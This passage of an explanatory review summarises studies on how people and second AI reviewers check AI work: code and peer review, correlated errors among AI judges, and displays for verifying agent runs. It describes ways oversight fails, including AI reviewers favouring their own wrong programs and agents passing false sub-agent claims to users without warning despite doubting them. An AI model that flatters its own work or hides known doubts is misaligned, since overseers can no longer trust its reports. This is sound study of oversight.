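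The study can't fully rule out another explanation, that the questions GPT-4 got wrong were also ones where web searches tend to mislead people. A comparison with people who hadn't seen GPT-4's answers would help, but the study had only ten. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, with scores that varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, near the bottom. Perhaps seeing the answers pulled everyone towards GPT-4's score, raising low scores and lowering high ones, but ten people who weren't part of the randomised comparison are too few to establish that.

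### A more optimistic experiment

These results conflict with those of an earlier, better-known experiment. In *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. "Scalable oversight" is research on how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The researchers suggested that participants did well partly because they cross-examined the model.

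Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a different pattern on the factual questions, where people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The best explanation may be that people gave their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. This strategy works well when the person and the model are right about different things, and it requires no skill at spotting the model's mistakes.

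This matters for supervision because people who beat the model only by knowing facts it lacks will have less to add as models learn more. Knowing more facts doesn't explain all of the 2022 result, though, because people also beat the model on questions about long passages of text, where general knowledge would not have helped much.

### Developers with an AI's code review

The experiments so far used questions with a single right answer. A code review is more open-ended, since a reviewer doesn't know how many faults there are. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI's review improves an experienced developer's review. The 29 participants had all worked professionally and had an average of 11 years of programming experience. Between them they reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines, into which the researchers had put 48 faults. Some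 were bugs, and others were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation.

Some developers had only the code. Others also had a review by GPT-4, whose comments they could keep, edit or delete. The rest had the code and a review that correctly described every planted fault and nothing else. To simulate a better AI reviewer than any that existed, the researchers wrote this last review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told participants that an AI had produced it.

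| Starting point | Planted faults in the final review (median) | Issues of all kinds reported (average) | Time (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 50% | 7.7 | 42 minutes |
| Code and GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 56 minutes |
| Code and a complete review | 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes |

Developers who had GPT-4's review found no more of the planted faults than developers working alone. They reported more issues in total, but two independent developers rated GPT-4's additional points as less serious than the planted faults and slightly less serious than the extra points people had found unaided. For example, GPT-4 missed that a program converting numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16, and it suggested comments for code that was already easy to follow.

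GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. If GPT-4 and a developer working alone had missed faults independently of each other, their combined list would have contained about 71% of them (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). That estimate is too high, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Still, developers who started from GPT-4's review ended up with only 50% of the faults, which suggests that they found fewer on their own than they would have with no review.

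Across all reviews, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines, while those with GPT-4's review commented on 371. Developers given the same AI review commented on much the same places. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI's comments drew attention to certain lines and away from the rest. They recommend that reviewers look at the code themselves before reading an AI's review, but they did not test that order.

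The complete review shows what a much stronger AI reviewer might change. Developers kept practically all of its comments, so their final reviews reported practically all the planted faults. They weren't significantly more confident, and they weren't faster, partly because they still had to read the comments and check them against the code. But every comment in that review was true, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have rejected a false one. Developers kept 89% of the GPT-4 comments on average, which could mean that most were valid or that people tend to leave reasonable-sounding comments in place.

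With 24 reviews per condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The extra 15 minutes or so was not statistically significant. GPT-4 is also a weak reviewer by current standards. The best model Yang and colleagues tested caught most of the bugs in their benchmark. That is a different test, but it suggests that a developer who kept such a model's comments would do better than these participants. But a better AI reviewer would not stop people from neglecting the code it doesn't mention.

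### Scientists judge the reviews

Whether reviews help people also depends on whether they are worth reading, and the best recent evidence on that comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own referees wrote some of the reviews, and agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote others. The agents could read each paper's supplementary files and computer code.

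The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. For each one, a scientist from the same subfield judged whether it was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. This took 469 hours. Earlier studies had mostly measured whether AI and human reviewers reached the same verdict on a paper, which is a poor test because human verdicts are inconsistent. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

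On the combined measure, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human referee on each paper. The other two models' pass rates did not differ significantly from that referee's. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% raised something that no human referee had mentioned.

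The comparison favours the AI reviewers in one respect, because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper. They averaged 4.2, while human referees averaged 8.8. A referee who lists every small complaint will have a lower pass rate than one who picks the best five, even if both noticed the same things.

Kim and colleagues also identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews that human referees did not share. Three of them accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: a poor grasp of a subfield's practices, losing track of material across long papers and their supplements, and treating minor issues as serious. Someone who knows the field can quickly spot criticisms that result from the first weakness, but an outsider may find them convincing. The AI reviewers also raised the same points as each other 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human referees, so a second AI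 review adds less than a second human one.

The AI agents had to support each criticism with quotes from the paper, its code or an outside source. One argued that a method for simulating molecules could fail without warning, and quoted the relevant lines of the submitted code and a passage from a software manual. A scientist could check the criticism against both. This resembles the display that helped Google's fact-checkers, except that here the claim came first. The study did not measure whether reading such a review would change anyone's opinion of a paper, or whether any change would be an improvement.

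### When a review helps

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Recchia and colleagues, who summarise the analysis, note that the overall loss disappears among studies from 2022 and 2023, so the average may depend on the period. Almost all of the experiments used weaker models than people use now.

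The fact-checking figures help explain the pattern. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences the AI got right and about 45% of those it got wrong. If those rates held for AI checkers of any quality, these raters would average about 82% with a checker that is right 90% of the time, so accepting the checker's verdicts without them would be more accurate. With a checker that is right 60% of the time, they would average about 70%, which is better than the checker alone, but raters who saw only the search results and quotes would average about 73%. Showing raters the reasoning and verdict would beat both alternatives only when the checker is right about three times in four, and then by a fraction of a percentage point.

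The rates wouldn't hold exactly, because sentences that are easy for an AI tend to be easier for people too. But the calculation shows why an AI's verdict can look helpful in an experiment. The verdict raises people's scores most when the AI is very accurate, which is also when their own judgment adds least.

A review is more useful to someone who can add their own knowledge to it. Suppose a programmer on a billing team knows that the firm's accountant reconciles totals to the cent, but an AI reviewer that sees only the diff does not. If the review says that tax is now rounded on every line, she knows at once that this matters and can confirm the effect on a sample invoice in a minute. If it says "minor rounding change, safe to merge", she may well accept that judgment, even though it depends on a fact the reviewer lacked.

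A review that doesn't mention the rounding rule could leave her worse off than no review. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment tended to stay near the lines that already had comments, so a page of sensible remarks about the tax function would keep her attention there. Writing down her own concerns first would avoid that, but she would have to do the reading she hoped the review would save her. The review might then also catch something she missed, and with a strong reviewer that separate benefit may be large.

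An AI review gives someone who can't read the code much less help in judging the work. It may still improve the program, because the coding agent can act on the comments. But if the agent and the reviewer disagree about the rounding rule, this person can settle it only by trusting one of them, or running an invoice through the program and asking the accountant whether the total is right.

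## Is a second AI an independent check on the first?

Teams usually add an AI reviewer hoping that an error will have to get past both the AI and a person. How much this protects them depends on how often the person misses the same errors as the AI reviewer, and on whether the AI reviewer tends to miss exactly the mistakes the first AI makes.

### The arithmetic of two checks

The number of errors that survive both checks is a product of four numbers:

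errors that get through = items × error rate × share the AI reviewer misses × share of those that the person also misses

Suppose that a team receives 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. Its AI reviewer catches 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |
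| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 1.2% of the cleared changes are faulty. If the person examines every flagged change and fixes the 40 real faults, only the ten faults among the cleared changes can get through.

Suppose that this person, working alone, would catch half of the 50 faults. If her misses are unrelated to the reviewer's, she catches half of the ten faults the reviewer missed, and five get through. But if 24 of the 25 faults she catches are among the 40 the reviewer has already flagged, she catches only one of the ten, and nine get through, even though she still catches half of all the faults. If she approves whatever the reviewer clears, all ten get through.

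Multiplying two average miss rates therefore works only if the person is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the AI reviewer missed it. That is unlikely, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. In CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues' set of known bugs, human reviewers had missed about 64% of the bugs that Claude Opus 5 missed, compared with 50% of the whole set. At that rate, six or seven of the ten faults would get through. The real number could be higher, because those human reviewers had not read the AI's review first, and a review can draw a reader's attention away from the code it doesn't mention.

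### Reviewers and the errors that agents make

The 80% in the example is also harder to estimate than it looks, because the team needs to know what share of its own agent's mistakes the reviewer catches. That may be much lower than the share of bugs the reviewer catches in general.

In the largest test of this, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) had ten coding models review code that the same ten models had written. Each wrong program was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers did not know which model had written the code. They could write and run their own tests, and had to accept each program, reject it, or abstain.

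None of the reviewers did well over the 21,800 reviews. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were stricter, but they still accepted at least 40% of the wrong programs and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling correct programs from wrong ones, accepting 77% of the wrong programs and rejecting 7.8% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 38 of the 50 faulty changes in the 1,000-change example would pass review, and about 4.2% of the cleared changes would be faulty, compared with 5% with no review.

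This is far worse than Claude Opus 5's result on CRBugBench. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. A reviewer on CRBugBench can make five comments and loses nothing if four are wrong, while here it had to give a single verdict. The faults in this experiment had also survived an agent's own testing, so most of the easy ones were already gone. A team whose agent tests its work before submitting it can likewise expect its reviewer to catch a smaller share of the remaining faults than reviewers catch on benchmarks of historical bugs.

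### The same mistakes in different models

Several reviewers help less if they make the same mistakes. Researchers have mostly measured this on simpler tasks, where an AI "judge" picks the better of two answers or labels a sentence.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with a known winner. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same items. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, one is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the other is wrong.

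The same correlation would make a second AI reviewer less useful in the 1,000-change example. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the 50 faults independently, 4% of the faults, or two, get past both. With a correlation of 0.56, about 13% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8), or six or seven faults, get past both. The second reviewer would then catch three or four of the faults the first missed, instead of eight. Reviewing code is a different task from picking answers, so the correlation for code review could be higher or lower.

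Adding more AI models to a panel quickly stops providing new information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

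A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a group of correlated judges is equivalent to, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges can never raise the equivalent number above about 2.6.

Some of these shared errors may be faults in the answer key. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so the majority label could be debatable. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. It concluded that the models sometimes agreed because the question itself was flawed. Measured correlations may therefore be somewhat too high.

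The evidence is mixed on whether models from different companies share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues found about the same error correlation among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and more among accurate models than among weak ones.

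The company that made a model may be a poor guide to how different it is from other models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file compressor to compare the writing of 38 models, since a compressor can shrink two texts together more if they share patterns. They also measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, after correcting for chance. By this measure, the pairs that wrote most differently shared about half as many errors as the pairs that wrote most alike. The overall association between similar writing and shared errors was modest, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

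Weaker models can also be more independent without giving better verdicts. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of the leading models had almost no correlation (0.07) with those of five smaller models that anyone can download. Adding the small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was 93.3% accurate.

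### Bugs that need outside knowledge

Reviewers can also share a mistake because none of them knows the relevant fact. Zietsman (2026) tested this in three small experiments in March 2026. Each experiment used five short functions with one planted bug apiece, and an AI reviewed each function five times.

Claude caught every textbook bug in every run, including a leap-year rule and an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages. The next five bugs broke conventions in fields such as insurance and finance. Claude caught three of them every time and a fourth in four runs out of five. The fifth was in a function that estimated interest rates in a way bond traders don't use. In all five runs, Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared that function correct.

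The last experiment used four reviewers, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and one from Amazon that ran on an Anthropic model. One function had swapped the fuel reserves that international rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught this every time, and the other three never did. Claude's reviews stated in every run that the swapped values were the official ones. All four reviewers also missed, in all 20 runs, a medical coding rule that bars certain codes for the external cause of an injury from being a patient's main diagnosis.

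The experiments are too small to show how often this happens, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the idea. But they show why adding reviewers can fail completely. A reviewer from another company helped with the fuel rule because it happened to have learned that rule, but no reviewer could help with the coding rule. The billing firm's rounding rule is harder still, because it depends on how one accountant reconciles her totals, which no model could have learned from public text.

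### Models that judge their own work

A model may also be too generous when it reviews its own work. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs, but 37% to 52% of the wrong programs by other models. They were also much less likely to reject their own correct programs. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of other models'. For four of the ten reviewers, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

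The reviewers couldn't see who had written the code, so their preference wasn't based on the author's name. One possible reason for it is that a model that misreads a request when writing code will misread it the same way when reviewing the code, and find that the program does what it expects. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier research that links the preference to how predictable a text is to the model judging it.

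Hiding the author's name therefore does little to reduce a model's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied models that ranked answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that all of them preferred their own output to some degree, though the preference was fairly small in GPT-4o.

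Not every study finds that AI judges favour their own or related models' output, and the exceptions mostly concern related models. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether three judges preferred feedback from a smaller model in their own family more often than other judges did. Two did, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while the third preferred it 2.8 points less often. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in any of the three families it examined, after allowing for question difficulty and answer quality.

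### Reports built on reports

Many agents hand parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents, and write their final report from the sub-agents' reports, so the person who reads it gets a secondhand account of the sub-agents' work.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what happens when a sub-agent is wrong. They asked 14 models to summarise three documents each, using a sub-agent that returned five-sentence summaries without the source text. In some of these summaries, the researchers had replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, they changed one summary to say that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on a technique called convolution, although the paper that introduced it proposed using attention instead.

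On average, the models repeated the false claim in their final answer 40.1% of the time, with a range of 22.5% to 61.4%. When they answered questions about a long document from a sub-agent's reading of it, the figure was 94.7%. A model that has only a summary often can't tell that a claim in it is false, so repeating the claim isn't always a fault. But the models also gave the false answer on 91.9% of the questions they had answered correctly without the sub-agent.

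Some models' recorded reasoning cast doubt on a tool's output, and sometimes included the correct value, but the models still gave the user the wrong one without a warning. When instructed to verify the tools' output, the models repeated fewer false claims, and their accuracy barely fell when the tools were right. Most of the 14 models were small or medium-sized. The researchers tested four of the strongest models only with false web search results, which those models repeated about half the time.

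In a chain of AI agents, an agent higher up may reject a false claim, but no one can recover a missing fact without returning to the primary work. If each of three agents kept 90% of the important facts it received, the last report would contain about 73% of them, even if none of the agents said anything false.

An agent can pass on its own mistakes in the same way when it builds on work it has already submitted as finished. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each starting from the code the previous one left. The agents completed about 95% of requests one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Much of that drop is ordinary compounding, since 20 independent requests at 95% would all succeed only 36% of the time. Agents also failed a request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when it followed an unnoticed mistake than when they attempted the same request on the original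 developers' code, which is better evidence of harm.

### What makes a second check more independent

Running the code is a stronger check than reading it, but only if the expected result comes from an independent source. The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study could run tests and nearly always did, but the tests they wrote failed the wrong program and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. A model that misunderstands a request will write tests with the same misunderstanding.

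Tests from human developers were more useful. When an agent failed these hidden tests, the researchers told it only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to fix its work. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, although the fixes also broke working features in somewhat more chains. In a follow-up with two models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of telling the agent only that it was wrong.

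A written specification adds independence when it contains a fact that the models lack. Zietsman discovered this by accident in his first attempt at the insurance and finance experiment, where the comments describing each function also stated the convention that the code broke. Claude could find the bug by comparing the comments with the code, so he had to rewrite the comments to test what Claude knew by itself. He also wrote specifications as examples that a computer could run, and these caught all 15 planted bugs. But he wrote these specifications knowing where the bugs were, which a team writing a specification for new code would not know.

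Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found no such benefit from giving a reviewer the original request. Three models reviewed 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors, with or without the request behind each one. Withholding the request made almost no difference to the strongest reviewer and slightly improved the scores of the other two, though the improvement could be due to chance. Many of the planted errors were wrong facts or contradictions, which a reviewer can often spot without knowing what the user asked for. A specification probably matters most for errors like the rounding rule, where the code looks fine by itself.

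Song mainly tested whether using a different model family helps. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the documents, and one review by Claude plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. If the two models had missed errors independently, the mixed pair would have found about 64%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The exact percentages are uncertain because a program matched comments to errors and Claude's results varied a lot between runs.

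*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the reviewer's ability matters more than its model family. Two models wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and returned either the original or a corrected version.

| Author | Solved without review | Solved after review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Solved after review by GPT-5.5 |
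|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 substantially improved its own work by reviewing it, so a second look can help even when author and reviewer are the same model. But when it reviewed Claude's code, it broke 13 correct solutions and fixed three. No combination of author and reviewer beat Claude working alone. The experiment applied corrections automatically, whereas a person reading the review could have rejected the bad ones.

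There is almost no direct evidence on whether a reviewer does better if it hasn't read the first AI's explanation. Song compared Claude reviewing a document in the conversation where it had written it with Claude reviewing only the document in a new session. The new session scored slightly higher, but the difference was well within chance, and the new session also hid the request from Claude. The case for hiding the explanation rests mainly on examples such as one from CRBugBench, in which every model trusted a misleading comment and description. A team could have its reviewer list problems from the code and the request before reading the agent's report. This would take little effort, but none of these experiments tested that order.

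## Which ways of presenting a summary make errors easier to find?

An AI reviewer often misses the same errors as the agent or the person, so it matters how well people can check a summary themselves. Designers have tried putting the evidence closer to the summary and getting people to think before they read it.

| Design | The idea behind it | For the invoicing bug |
|---|---|---|
| Links from each claim to its source | The reader can check a sentence without searching | "Added tests" opens the list of changed files |
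| Flowchart of the agent's steps | The reader can see how the agent got there | Boxes for "edit tax function" and "run tests" |
| Checklist of requirements, with a list of assumptions | The reader compares the result with the request | "New tests cover discounts: not found" |
| Evidence without a conclusion | The reader has to draw the conclusion | The diff and the command log, without the word "fixed" |
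| Deciding first | The reader forms a view before the account can influence it | The programmer notes which files should change, then opens the report |

Most of these designs make checking faster, but the evidence that they help people catch more errors is much weaker. Several made people more confident without making them much more accurate.

### Source links

A link makes a claim easier to check, but it also makes the claim look well supported, even to readers who don't open it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some saw no citations, some saw one or five relevant web pages, and others saw pages the researchers had picked at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them,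 even when the citations were random, although random citations raised trust less than relevant ones.

Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though they could see a citation's address by moving the mouse over its number. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because they were already suspicious of them. The study can't show whether citations help people catch errors, because it measured trust, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

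*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured how the presentation of an AI's answers affects people's ability to find errors. Its 308 participants answered two-option trivia questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water, after reading an AI's answer that was sometimes wrong. The answer came with three web links, a paragraph of explanation, both, or neither.

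| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Participants without help agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

Links alone made people more likely to agree with the AI's correct answers and less likely to agree with its wrong ones. Participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time, but 45 wrote that they went against the AI when a linked page contradicted it. AI-written accounts usually include explanations, though, and when an explanation was present, links only reduced agreement with wrong answers to about the level with neither links nor an explanation. Links also raised people's confidence on the questions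 the AI got wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

The links in this study were also unusually good. The researchers found them real, relevant and generally accurate, even when the answer above them was wrong, so anyone who opened one had a fair chance of seeing the contradiction. If a source contained the same mistake as the answer, opening it would only make the mistake look better supported.

### References in a patient's summary

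Doctors in one hospital study liked having references, but often answered questions without going back to the record. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o summarised the histories of patients with heart failure. Eight physicians then answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, using only the full record for four patients and the record plus a summary for the other four.

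Physicians averaged 9.5 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Practice had a larger effect, with the average falling from 12.5 minutes on the first patient to 8.6 on the last. Accuracy was about the same, at 87% with the summary and 88% without. All eight physicians still said they were likely to use such summaries, and seven thought the summaries would save them time.

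Physicians who relied more on the summary finished faster, but this doesn't show that the summary saved them time. They chose when to use it, and may have gone to the record for harder questions.

When physicians had a summary, they answered about 70% of the questions without consulting the record. They were right on 88% of those questions, about the same as when they used the record. But the researchers had not planted any errors, so the study can't show whether the summary's references to source notes would have helped anyone catch one. The references were also awkward to use because they listed the types and dates of the notes at the bottom of the summary, without links. A physician who wanted to check a sentence had to scroll down and then find the note in the record. One suggestion was to show the source when the reader hovers over a reference.

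### Highlighting

Highlighting shows the reader which part of a source matters. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and the places where their answers used those facts. The coloured highlights let a reader trace a step in the answer back to the question. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes for each. Some saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

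Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 without them. They recognised more of the right answers (84% against 79%) but fewer of the wrong ones (55% against 72%). The highlights seem to have made answers look well supported, even when the reasoning between the highlighted facts was wrong.

If these rates held whatever the share of wrong answers, highlighting would improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong. For example, if 10 of 100 answers were wrong, students with highlights would judge about 82 correctly, compared with 78 without, but they would accept four or five of the wrong answers instead of about three. A supervisor whose main job is to stop errors would do better without highlights, even though her overall accuracy would be lower.

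Highlighting doesn't always have this effect. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people's judgments about tutoring, highlighting didn't significantly change how often they went along with an AI's wrong suggestions. Experience seems to have mattered more. With highlighting, tutors made the same mistake as the AI on about 65% of its wrong suggestions, compared with 79% for people recruited online.

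### Passages without a verdict

Google's fact-checkers did best when they saw an AI's search results and chosen quotes but not its conclusion. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a later experiment. It asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong.

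One group had the full article, another had only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer, and the last had only an AI-written explanation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of mistakes did. The last two columns of this table are estimates calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the details were wrong.

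| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Right details accepted | Wrong details rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 81% |
| AI's explanation | 25 | 98% | about 40% |

The paragraphs saved time and helped people catch errors about as well as the full article did, but people who read them rejected more correct details. The explanations saved the most time, but people who read them missed most of the errors. These readers rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the other groups rated their articles or paragraphs, but they placed more trust in the AI that had extracted the details.

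This test was unfavorable to explanations because the researchers told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The AI sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. Participants also thought that a different AI was checking the answers and would explain whether each one was correct. An AI that tried to find errors would mislead people less often.

### Showing the route or the result

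The displays described so far show answers drawn from documents, but an agent's work also includes the steps it took. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed errors in the long trace of the web agent Magentic-UI. They then tried three shorter displays.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots. The third display, which the researchers called a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum memberships would not bring guests. It did not show the order of the steps.

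Twelve employees of a large technology company, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used all three displays to judge finished runs. They recognised wrong answers in 9 of 23 judgments (39%) with the flowchart, 12 of 23 (52%) with the citations and 15 of 23 (65%) with the specification. A flowchart shows little except the process, and a reasonable-looking process often reassured people who accepted wrong answers.

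The ranking is only suggestive, because each display had its own three tasks, two of which had a wrong answer. The errors in the specification's tasks may have been the easiest to find. Participants also spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the specification, compared with about five with the citations, and went back to the full trace more often. Some found it confusing to see requirements without the steps behind them, which may have helped if it made them check the trace.

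In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary trace with a new interface they had built around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it and a yellow question mark if the answer was unknown. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight runs each, half with each display, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two.

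| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The accuracy difference is two judgments out of 48. The paper's other averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so both extra correct judgments were about correct answers. Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but with so few cases, this could be chance. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error was larger, though also uncertain. Participants could use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

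The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. One participant said of the agent, "It just seems like it's 100% confident [with] the check mark." The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. Any automatic system that relied only on the trace would make the same mistake. A reader therefore has to check a tick like any other claim by the agent.

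### Reopening the agent's pages

HANSEL, which Zhang and colleagues presented in June 2026, lets users check a web agent's work on the pages it used. An ordinary link to a shopping or property site often opens the page without the agent's search terms or filters, so the user has to set them up again. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages the answer depended on, then rebuilds each one with the agent's searches, filters and scroll position. It highlights the relevant parts in red.

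In one test case, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park, a separate city nearby. The page in HANSEL shows the wrong location in the search box, where the user can correct it without filtering for student housing and sorting by price again.

Fourteen people each completed eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat display that showed the agent's answer and source links. Both displays included the full trace. The agent's answer was wrong in half the tasks, and participants had to submit the correct answer, not just accept or reject the agent's.

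| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on tasks answered correctly | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89% | 96% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time saving is fairly well established and easy to explain. With the ordinary display, participants often repeated the agent's searches in a separate browser, but with HANSEL they finished half of the correctly answered tasks without leaving the tool. The accuracy gain is not statistically significant. On the tasks where the agent was wrong, it amounts to two more correct submissions out of 28. Participants' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had taken them correctly.

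HANSEL makes checking easier, but participants seem to have used most of the benefit to finish sooner, and a user with many runs to approve would probably do the same. In theory, easier checking should also lead people to catch more errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes earlier research with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task.

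### Deciding first

Another approach is to delay the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos popularized the idea in research on AI advice with *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their prompts, which they called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt quick agreement, for example by making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. The prompts reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings would therefore tend to reject the most effective designs.

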